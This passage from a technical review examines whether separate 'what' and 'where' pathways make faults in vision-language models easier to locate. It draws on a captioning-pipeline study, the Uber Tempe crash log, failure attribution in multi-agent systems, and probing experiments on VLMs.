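2. Remove the pathway's output from the finished model. A loss shows that the model depends on the pathway, but not that the pathway was worth adding. If there is no loss, the pathway may be either unused or redundant.
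3. Swap the pathway's output between inputs that have different correct answers, and leave everything else alone. If accuracy still doesn't fall, the model is probably ignoring the content.
4. Run the removal and the swap on location tasks and on naming tasks of similar difficulty, and count unusable answers separately from wrong ones. Then disable the "what" pathway and look for the opposite pattern.
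5. Apply a random disturbance of the same size to the same layers, to see whether the location task is simply fragile.

Suppose a model scores 80% on location and 90% on naming. Removing the "where" pathway lowers location to 50% and naming to 88%, removing the "what" pathway lowers location to 77% and naming to 45%, and randomly disturbing either pathway changes neither score by more than 2 points. That would be strong evidence that the pathways do different work. If randomly disturbing the "where" pathway also lowered location to 50%, the result of removing it would be very weak evidence about what the pathway carries.

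No study described here completes the procedure. Li and colleagues removed and swapped GeoReader's geometry, but they did so only on MindCube questions and didn't compare the effect with that of a random disturbance of equal size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues have the best random controls but did not swap content between questions. For G2VLM, the comparison with a model that lacks a geometric expert covers only the first step. Swapping the geometric expert's features between sets of photographs would be a good place to start because it would take little compute and no retraining.

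## Finding the faulty component in systems built from parts

An engineer can read GeoReader's camera estimates. In some AI systems, people can read and correct the results that every part passes on. If the fourth premise is correct and separation makes failures easier to locate, it should do so in these systems.

### A captioning system with three components

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three components, each of which learned its job separately:

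- The visual detector lists words that might describe the photograph, including objects and activities, and gives each word a score. It knows the 1,000 most common words in the training captions.
- The language model uses the list to write 500 likely captions. It doesn't receive the photograph.
- The reranker compares the captions with the photograph and chooses one.

The researchers paid people online to rate the captions for 1,000 photographs. Only 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory, meaning that most raters gave them at least 4 out of 5.

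To find out which component to improve, the researchers had workers correct each component's output by hand. For the detector, workers looked at the photograph and corrected the list of objects and activities. For the language model, they removed captions that were not fluent or made no sense, without seeing the photograph. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers put each correction back into the system, ran the remaining steps, and asked people to rate the new caption.

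| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Gain relative to 57.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The system's designers knew it well and could read every component's output, but they wrongly expected that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker.

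This kind of test favors the reranker because it comes last. Someone choosing among ten finished captions can avoid one that mentions an object that isn't there, so correcting the reranker also makes up for some of the detector's mistakes. The 15.8 points therefore measure how much a perfect reranker would help, not how many errors began in the reranker. Even a perfect reranker could not fix every caption, because for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

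The gains from the three separate corrections add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, whereas in the imaginary program most of the gain appeared only after the engineer corrected both pathways. The close match can still hide interactions between components, because two opposite errors in the sum can cancel out. The sum counts a caption twice if either of two corrections would rescue it, and leaves the caption out if it needs both. The published results don't include corrections to pairs of components, so they don't show how often each happened and aren't enough to calculate Shapley values.

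Within the detector, correcting only the objects raised the proportion of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, while correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. That drop amounts to seven captions and could be due to chance, but Nushi and colleagues also found a reason for it in the language model, which sometimes could not make a sensible sentence from a correct activity and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office".

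The full set of corrections and ratings cost up to $1,850. Nearly half went to the language model, where the corrections gained only 15 captions. This was still cheap compared with rebuilding a component to see whether that helped.

### A blender on a cake

The system described one photograph, which contained no blender, as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender", but with a score of only 0.57. The language model then combined the words into an unlikely sentence. The reranker chose that sentence even though it had access to the photograph and the sentence contained a low-scoring word.

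Any one of the components could have kept the blender out of the caption. An engineer who corrected only the detector and got a good caption might conclude that the detector was at fault, but correcting only the reranker might also have worked. Getting a good result by fixing one component therefore does not show that the others worked properly.

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) attribute the difficulty of finding the faulty component to a lack of specifications, the rules that determine whether an output is correct for a given input. They compare the captioning system with a program that calculates taxes in three steps: income, deductions and the final report. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault lies in the income step, since the deductions step handled the number it received correctly.

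The captioning system has no such rule for its language model. The model is supposed to write likely sentences from a list that may contain mistakes, and the blender sentence was only 108th of its 500 suggestions. The system's components have clear interfaces but no clear division of responsibility. Whether the blender sentence counts as a fault in the language model therefore depends on how much the designers expected that model to make up for the detector, and the reranker to make up for both.

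### A correction that made the caption worse

Another photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector correctly listed all three, but also listed a computer, which was not there. The system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer".

Workers removed "computer" from the list, and the remaining words received the maximum score of 1.0, up from 0.63 for "glasses". The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to wear them.

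The correction removed a real detector error, but an engineer who looked only at the captions would conclude that the detector had worked better before. A component can therefore be faulty even if fixing it doesn't improve the system's output, because a second fault may be hiding the benefit. In this case, the engineer would also have to correct the language model before the better word list could help.

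Kästner and colleagues point out that fixing one part of an ordinary program can expose a fault that already existed in another. The same is true of the teddy bear caption, since the language model's assumption about who wears glasses did not change. But a learned component may also come to compensate for an earlier one's usual mistakes, and then perform worse when those mistakes disappear. An engineer who replaces one component may therefore have to retrain the ones after it, which reduces one of the main benefits of keeping them separate.

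### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct what the software had done in the last few seconds before the crash because it had recorded its intermediate results.

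The software worked roughly as follows:

1. It detected an object with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
2. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. It predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It generally expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to travel along that lane, and treated "other" objects as stationary.
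4. It planned the car's movements to avoid the predicted paths.

Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The log shows how often this happened:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
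| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the evidence about where she was going. In terms of the fault table, the identity pathway W fed the location pathway L, so a fault in W appeared as an error in L.

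An earlier correct prediction would have left enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with the braking increasing by no more than 5 m/s³. The stopping distance under these limits is about 42 metres:

- Full braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up. In that time the car travels 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.7 metres and slows to 20 − 5 × 1.4² / 2 = 15.1 metres per second.
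- At full braking it then needs another 15.1² / (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. It was also not designed to brake as hard as it could just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

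### How far the log settles the blame

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The parts were following their design, but the design included a faulty rule for combining their results. An alarm that monitors each component for breakdowns would not detect this kind of fault.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. This repair was sensible but may not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the class had stayed the same long enough for the software to use earlier positions, but it still predicted that the woman would travel along the lane. That was its default prediction for vehicles and bicycles, and it had only a few moments of her movement that could have changed it.

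Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that the new version would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before. This version kept an object's earlier positions and no longer delayed braking, but it also included other changes, so the test cannot show how much any one change contributed. Uber could have measured this by running the same data with one change at a time, as Nushi and colleagues did with the captions.

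The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which was off when Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate the system's performance. They still suggest that a separate safety system could have prevented the death without any repair to the software that incorrectly predicted her path.

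The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than any of these technical faults, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Investigators could use the log to explain the software's behaviour almost step by step, but to determine what caused the crash they also had to consider whose job it was to catch the software's mistakes.

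### Modular and end-to-end driving

Some developers build self-driving systems from many models, while others train a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into actions such as steering. Kästner and colleagues describe this as a continuing tension in research. Their example of a system built from parts is Baidu's Apollo, which combined 18 learned models.

The best argument for building a system from parts is that investigators can examine what the parts send each other. The Tempe log contained classes and predicted paths because one part had to send them to another. An end-to-end network need not produce either, so its log might contain only sensor data and steering commands. Investigators would then know that the car had failed to brake, but they could not look up how it had classified the woman.

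Separate parts also let designers add simple rules for resolving conflicts. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and the map each output a speed, the car can use the lowest. If the car drives too slowly, an engineer can see which part produced that speed.

However, the interfaces between parts can themselves cause failures. Uber's designers had to decide what would happen to an object's history when its class changed, and they made a bad choice. An end-to-end network has no such hand-written rule, and it could learn to use an object's past movement regardless of its class. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of parts. Apollo's 18 models form 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs, although many of these pairs may never exchange information directly.

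An end-to-end network could also have such faults. It could learn to ignore movement in some situations, and no written rule would reveal this. Engineers can replay recorded sensor data through a new version of either kind of system and check whether it brakes. If the system has separate parts, they can also check whether it brakes for the right reason. The 2018 Tempe crash is good evidence that this extra information is useful, but it is a single case and provides no comparison with an end-to-end system.

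### Finding the faulty agent

More systematic evidence comes from teams of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in steps. One agent might search the web while another does calculations and a third checks the answer. They communicate in ordinary language, so an engineer can read all their messages.

Researchers call the search for the mistake "failure attribution". They usually try to find the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The Who&When collection contains 184 failed runs in which people have marked the agent and the step.

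*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each step relied on. It flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses the decisive error. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct tables at step 12, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* at step 16, so the final answer was five films instead of six. The method correctly chose step 16, although the wrong number did not appear until step 19.

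With the best of three language models, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs but the exact step in only 52.7%. The simplest method, which gives the same language model the whole log and asks for the answer, found the step in 17.9%. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the marked step in 71.7% of runs, which would save an engineer a lot of reading.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) looks for errors at the handoffs between steps. In one example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Knowing that the agent had used the program's output would not reveal the error, so BLADE also has to check whether the agent used it correctly.

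An experiment on four sets of runs supports this distinction. A list of which steps depended on which had mixed effects on accuracy, but adding the results of the handoff checks raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on every set. The gains are modest, but they show, as the Tempe log does, that a record of what each part did with its input is more informative than a record of how the parts are connected.

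### Natural and injected failures

Both methods did better on *Who&When Pro*, where researchers caused the failures deliberately. They made each of the 12,326 failed runs by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. They kept an injected error only if it turned success into failure (*ReCast*, 2026). The next table compares the results and gives BLADE's accuracy separately for each set of runs.

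| Method and runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| DeFA, natural failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, injected failures (text only) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| BLADE, natural failures in a hand-designed team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE, natural failures in automatically designed teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE, injected failures in Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| BLADE, injected failures in DyLAN | 59.2% | 56.6% |
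| BLADE, injected failures in MetaGPT | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The hand-designed team was also based on Magentic-One, so two of these rows concern much the same system. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of the failures that researchers injected into this system, but in only 31.0% of those that arose naturally.

Part of the difference may come from the length of the runs. Among the injected failures in Magentic-One, BLADE's accuracy was 78.8% for runs with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% for longer ones. Injected failures are also easier to diagnose in principle, because each has a known error that was enough to make an otherwise successful run fail. They reliably test whether a method can find a single fault, but are a poor guide to how it handles natural failures, in which several agents may have made mistakes. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) argues that failures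 in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors, which methods that correct one step at a time cannot capture.

Some failures are not caused by any single agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs, which found that poor coordination and faulty system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. The right repair may therefore be to change how the agents work together, even if a diagnostic method has traced the failure to one agent.

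### What the log has to contain

Readable messages help only if the log includes the ones needed to find the fault. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete logs of what each part received and produced. They then removed some of this information and asked language models to find the fault, giving the models the correct answer to the task in each case.

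With complete logs, the best log-reading method identified the responsible part in 65.9% of runs and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step, to test what would have happened otherwise, raised the accuracy for steps to 33.3%. These tests used models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the comparison between complete and incomplete logs is still informative. An agent's bad answer may be a mistake or a reasonable response to bad instructions, and it is often impossible to tell which from the output alone.

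Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently. If one agent makes a mistake that another was supposed to catch, they blame the second agent for missing it, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Under this rule, the fault in the blender caption would probably lie with the reranker, which was supposed to reject captions that did not match the photograph. Under a rule that assigns fault to the earliest mistake, it would lie with the detector. Two engineers could therefore agree on every event in a log and still disagree about which component was at fault. The NTSB's conclusion about Tempe resembles Chen and colleagues' rule, since the operator was there to catch the software's errors.

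### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts agree on which steps helped cause a failure. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%.

The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas about how the agents should have done the task. In one example, an expert who thought the agents should have searched the web first blamed an early decision to write code, while another found that decision acceptable and blamed a later step. According to In and colleagues, it is therefore a mistake to assume that each failure has a single root cause, and low scores on earlier tests partly reflect that assumption.

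The experts probably disagreed less about the most important error than the figures suggest. They could mark any number of steps, so a strict expert and a lenient one might agree on the worst mistake but differ over several minor ones. When Chen and colleagues' experts had to choose one responsible part and one step, they agreed fairly well, though better on the part (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on the step (0.64).

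In and colleagues recommend ranking the suspect steps by how many judges mark them, so that an engineer can start with the steps every judge considers wrong. They found that combining the answers of several different language models produced a better ranking than asking one model repeatedly. A ranked list also more accurately represents cases like the blender caption, where three components contributed to one error.

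An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes instructions for agents based on their past failures. The agents then scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher on new tasks than when the system relied on its own analysis. A wrong diagnosis probably does little harm here if the resulting advice is still sensible, but it could do a lot of harm in a car.

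### What separation gives an engineer

An engineer building the kettle-finding program could log what each part receives and produces, including anything passed between the pathways, test the parts separately, and try component fixes. All three measures depend on interfaces that people can read, and dividing a system into two pathways does not guarantee those. G2VLM's experts, for example, exchange vectors, which nobody could correct by hand the way Nushi and colleagues' workers corrected a list of words.

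These measures can narrow the search and show which repair is worth making, even when they cannot identify a single faulty component. Three components were at fault in the blender caption, and fixing a real fault made the teddy bear caption worse. In Tempe, the most revealing fault was in the rule that joined "what" to "where".

This evidence supports a modest version of the fourth premise, that readable interfaces make failures easier to investigate. But Nushi and colleagues, the NTSB and the researchers who study agents all worked on divided systems, and supporting the full premise would require comparing those with undivided ones.

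## Finding failures inside undivided vision-language models

An ordinary VLM has one visual pathway, so engineers can't test a "what" part and a "where" part separately. They can still work out what went wrong by changing the image or the question, or by reading the model's internal activity. The fourth premise holds only if separate pathways make failures easier to locate than these methods do. Most undivided VLMs have one internal boundary, between the vision encoder and the language model, and many of the methods rely on it.

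### Four questions about a wrong answer

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require recognising something in a photograph and knowing a fact about it. In one example, a VLM placed Mukden Palace in Beijing instead of Shenyang. A follow-up question showed that the model had mistaken the palace for the Forbidden City. In another example, a VLM recognised a pale tussock moth but said it was native to the East Coast of North America, when it comes from Asia and Europe.

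To tell such cases apart, the researchers used an attribution tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next test:

1. Does the model recognise the subject? It must answer yes to the correct name and no to three similar but wrong names.
2. If it doesn't, did it recognise the subject before the researchers degraded the image? If so, the outcome is a visual-evidence failure. If not, it is an unknown entity.
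3. If it does recognise the subject, does it answer the original question correctly? If so, the outcome is a success.
4. If it answers wrongly, does it succeed once the question names the subject? If so, the outcome is an unrecallable fact. If not, it is an unknown fact.

The first test is fairly strict. A model that always answers yes will fail it, and one that guesses at random will pass only 1 time in 16, or (1/2)⁴. The fourth test works like a component fix in a pipeline because it replaces the model's own recognition with the correct name. The engineer can put that name in the question, so the model doesn't need a separate recognition module.

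The researchers applied the tree to four VLMs: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They discarded any question that one of the models could answer from a blank white image, which left 6,979. Unknown facts were usually the most common outcome. They accounted for 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals, and for about 37% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

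Running all these tests on every question would be slow and would require knowing the correct name. Vo and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict each result from the model's internal activity before it answered. The next table gives the best probe's average score for each decision. A perfect probe would score 100, and the score for random guessing depends on how common each result is.

| Decision | Best probe | Random guessing |
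|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded image or unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Correct or wrong answer | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe that scored 97.0 may only have had to detect image damage, because the researchers had blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged every image in one group and none in the other. The last score is barely better than guessing, so the probes could hardly tell a missing fact from one that the model failed to retrieve.

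### Sending each failure to a remedy

The researchers then used the probes' predictions to choose a remedy, which GPT-5 carried out by repairing the image, identifying the subject, rewriting the question to include the name the VLM had given, or supplying relevant facts. The original VLM then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 6.3% to 45.6% on plants and animals.

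These gains show that the whole procedure is useful, but they do not measure how accurate the diagnosis was. Vo and colleagues compared the new answers with the models' unaided ones, and the largest share of the improvement usually came from cases where GPT-5 supplied facts. Supplying facts for every question, without any diagnosis, might have produced much of that improvement. Comparing the chosen remedies with randomly assigned ones would test the diagnosis better.

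The researchers also warn that their labels do not establish what caused a failure. A model might pass the recognition test but identify the subject too coarsely to answer a detailed question about it, and the tree would then wrongly attribute the failure to missing knowledge. The tree also has no test of location. It separates seeing from knowing, which is useful to an engineer but differs from the division between the two visual streams.

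### Visual information that the model doesn't use

If a VLM calls a red traffic light green, its encoder may have failed to represent the colour, or the language model may have failed to use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens, using more than 6,000 images and questions about colour, material and shape.

A language model's output layer scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The researchers applied this output layer to the image tokens at every layer of the language model and checked whether, for example, "red" ranked above other colours in the tokens covering the traffic light. A small classifier combined the results from all the layers, and another classifier checked for evidence of the object itself. The image tokens came before the question, so they could not contain information from it.

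The probes found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Probes make mistakes too, so the researchers also made the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object. Suppose a probe finds nothing in a proportion *P* of the original errors and in a proportion *Q* after the blurring. The proportion of errors in which the model had the evidence but did not use it is then at least

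1 − *P* / *Q*

With *P* = 0.2 and *Q* = 0.8, the formula gives 75%. It assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does after the blurring. The resulting lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

Increasing the model's attention to the object gave the diagnosis some independent support. It corrected errors twice as often when the probes had found evidence as when they had not. This is more convincing than another probe would have been, because the diagnosis predicted which failures a repair would fix.

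*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes another way to tell whether the encoder or the language model caused an error, by masking parts of the picture. If masking some other area affects a wrong answer more than masking the object does, the encoder probably failed to find the object. Otherwise, the language model may have attached the wrong position to the object's name, a version of the binding problem.

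### Counting coloured blocks

The gap between what a probe could recover and what a model answered was larger in an October 2026 benchmark. Each object was made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, and the task was to count the blocks of each colour from two opposite views. People succeeded 93.3% of the time, though only 30 took part, compared with 7.2% for the best of 16 models. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for only 3.0% of objects, but a probe at the input to its language model recovered the exact counts for 65.0%.

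This suggests that the encoder had passed on enough information for the language model to do much better. But a successful probe shows only that the answer can be computed from the activity. A sufficiently powerful probe could also learn to extract the counts from the pixels themselves. This probe had learned from 800 other objects which image tokens to attend to. Simpler probes, which averaged the tokens and trained on far fewer objects, recovered the exact counts at most 3.5% of the time.

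Training the language model while leaving the encoder unchanged gave better evidence, raising accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%. The original encoder's output was therefore good enough for a language model to use. But the training may have taught the language model a new skill, so the result does not show that the model already had the counts in a usable form.

The trained model also didn't use its counts properly when it worked from the images. It named the most common colours correctly 35.0% of the time from the images, but 74.2% of the time when it received its own counts as text, so the counts were often good enough to answer the question. An engineer could find this fault without a separate counting module, because the model could write its counts down and read them back.

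### When the probe is right and the conclusion is wrong

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a stronger warning about probes in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, and compared its answers with what a probe could read from its activity. They then repeated the questions with a plain grey image. In the version with two possible answers, random guessing would be right half the time.

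| Direction | Probe | Model, real image | Model, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| Front or back | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on above and below, the one direction for which removing the image made no difference. In a further experiment, amplifying the relevant activity raised accuracy by 21 points with the real image and 19 points with the grey one, so almost none of the improvement depended on the image. Someone who saw only the first two columns would probably conclude that the model had the information and needed help using it, and the 21-point gain alone would seem to confirm this.

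Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the model's habit of answering "above", but that can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed habit carries no information about which objects are below. The wording of the questions probably gave clues, since a lamp, for example, is more likely to be above a table than below it. Even with the grey image, the model averaged 70.3% when both answers counted equally, whereas a fixed habit would produce 50%. Probing the model's activity with grey images would help show how much of the 94.1% came from the question.

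For front and back, the model did worse with the image than without it, so it was using the image but giving the opposite answer. The same model judged depth correctly in other tests, though its below-chance score here might have led an engineer to add a geometry encoder. The researchers suspect it had learned a different convention for questions about the camera's viewpoint. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which had a similar problem, they rotated part of the internal activity by about 180 degrees and raised accuracy from 21% to 77% without any training.

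The researchers found much the same pattern in most of the 14 models they tested. The grey-image test is easy to run and needs no access to the model's internal activity, so there is little reason to omit it. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) uses a similar comparison to choose between adjusting the threshold for an answer, declining to answer, and adapting the model.

### Diagnosis without a boundary

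Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, tested a simpler spatial judgement by showing VLMs surfaces covered in random dots and asking how steeply the surfaces slanted. People's estimates rise smoothly with the real slant, although they are usually too low. The VLMs mostly gave the same few answers, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the picture showed. Neither more detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem.

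The researchers trained a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum, on the image tokens entering the language model. In three VLMs, the probe accounted for 83% to 89% of the variation in slant, with an average error of 10 to 15 degrees. Such a simple probe can do little of the computation itself, so this result is better evidence of usable information in the tokens than the block-counting probe's result. Fine-tuning one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reduced the average error of its answers from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, though they still clustered around certain values.

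These results place the problem after the encoder, but the researchers could not narrow it down much further. They disabled each of the 576 attention heads in that model's language model, one at a time, then did the same with 784 heads in a larger one. Disabling a single head never made the answers vary smoothly with the slant. The fault may be spread across many heads or lie elsewhere in the language model.

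Chameleon-7B is a harder case because it lacks the usual boundary between a vision encoder and a language model. It turns the image into codes, and a single network processes these together with the text from the first layer. From layer 12 to layer 30, probes at the image positions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in slant. At layer 31, the last, the figure fell to 6.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the final step towards producing language discards the geometry.

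The drop does not show where an answer would go wrong. When the last layer computes an answer, its attention uses the image vectors that enter the layer, so any changes the layer makes to those vectors cannot affect the answer. A more informative test would probe the position where the model produces its answer, as Liao and colleagues did in their models. Probes can trace information through a network like Chameleon, but they cannot assign a fault to "vision" or "language" when the same layers do both jobs. Removing one direction from Chameleon's activity harmed navigation more than logic, so the lack of a boundary doesn't rule out specialisation.

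### Routes that change with the question

Visual information can take different routes to the answer even within an ordinary language model. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced these routes in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* by asking a model the same question about two pictures with different answers. They copied internal vectors from the run on the second picture into the run on the first and checked whether the answer changed to match the second picture.

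When Qwen3-VL-4B had to recognise an object, copying the image tokens changed the answer but copying the question's tokens had no effect, so the model was using the image tokens directly. For questions about how two objects were arranged, the information first moved into the question's tokens, and the model got the answer from there.

The routes are not tied to "what" and "where", although the split between them slightly resembles that division. When the model had to locate a single object, it used the direct route for simple drawings and the route through the question for photographs. Giving it a list of possible answers also made it rely more on the question's tokens when recognising objects, so labelling the direct route "what" would be wrong once the question's format changed.

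The routes can also replace one another. When the researchers blocked the direct route, recognition of simple shapes stayed perfect, and recognition in photographs rose by 1.4 points. The copying experiment had shown that the model normally used this route, so it must have switched to the other route. From the ablation alone, the direct route would have seemed to do nothing. This violates the locality assumption, because the undamaged part took over work that it does not normally do.

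Such a backup keeps the model working, but a fault in the direct route might cause no errors until the other route also failed. By contrast, blocking the flow from the image to the question's tokens lowered accuracy on questions about arrangements in photographs by 34.9 points. An engineer needs copying to find which route a model uses and blocking to test whether the model can work without it.

### Do errors divide into "what" and "where"?

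Separate pathways would help most with diagnosis if errors also fell into two groups, those that name the wrong thing and those that put the right thing in the wrong place. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides a large set of labelled failures. Its 522 tasks are questions about things that a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit into a gap or whether a diver can see a certain fish. People were right 93.1% of the time, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, 53.6%.

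The researchers collected 8,573 failures from 24 models and assigned each to one of eleven causes, except a few where the model gave no definite answer. The next table groups the causes by how well they fit the two streams. This grouping is not part of the original study.

| Group | Causes | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | Misidentified object, person or role | 1,702 | 19.9% |
| "Where" | Wrong orientation, size, distance, depth, viewpoint or line of sight | 3,194 | 37.3% |
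| Neither or unclear | Missed cue, hidden quantity, motion or sequence, intent, consequence, no definite answer | 3,677 | 42.9% |

More than half of the failures therefore fit one of the two groups. Counting errors about motion as "where", as the two-stream account might suggest, would raise that group to 45.2%, but over a third of the failures would still fit neither. The largest cause, at 21.3%, was overlooking the decisive cue, which might concern an object's identity, its position or something else.

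These proportions depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The researchers rejected questions that a close look at the picture could settle, which probably removed many simple identification errors. The causes of failure also depended much more on the task than on the model. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. The labels may therefore be better evidence of what makes a question difficult than of which part of a particular model is faulty.

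The labels are also uncertain because Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. For example, GPT-6 Astra answered that the diver could see the fish, which was behind him. It may have misjudged which way the diver was facing or picked out the wrong fish, and the text does not show which.

Giving models tools to crop and enlarge the pictures provided a more direct test. Across four combinations of model and tools, misidentifications fell from 181 to 147, and errors about which way something faced fell from 117 to 93. Cases where a model mistook an overlap in the picture for real alignment in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101. A closer look evidently helps with some errors and not others, but the split is not between "what" and "where", because errors about direction fell by about the same proportion as misidentifications.

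Assigning one main cause to each failure also hides combinations of causes. *VLTest* (2026) looks for these by changing the image and the question separately and then together. Suppose the correct answer initially scores 10 points above the next-best answer, and each change reduces that lead by 6. The model passes with either change alone but fails with both, even though the changes don't interact. Among the joint failures that the method could classify, only 16.5% involved a real interaction between image and text. In the rest, the sum of the two separate effects predicted the failure. As with the blender caption, fixing the model's response to either change might prevent these failures.

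### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have planted known faults in matched divided and undivided models and measured how often the faults are found in each. Researchers nevertheless often assume that faults are easier to find in divided models. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), for example, says faults are significantly easier to trace in a modular self-driving system.

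Existing work covers parts of the experiment. *DeepLocalize* (2021) describes a tool that located 21 of 40 bugs in deep-learning programs. It also suggests exploring whether splitting a network into modules would help. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) tested four such tools on real and deliberately planted faults. Even the tool with the highest recall found only 31% of the faults on average. Neither study compared divided networks with undivided ones.

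In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,997 written explanations of how to answer a question about an image. The best of 12 VLMs named the type of error correctly 66.65% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for human experts. These errors were in the explanations, not in a model. The category for visual errors also combined misidentified objects with misread spatial relations, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model can tell "what" errors from "where" errors.

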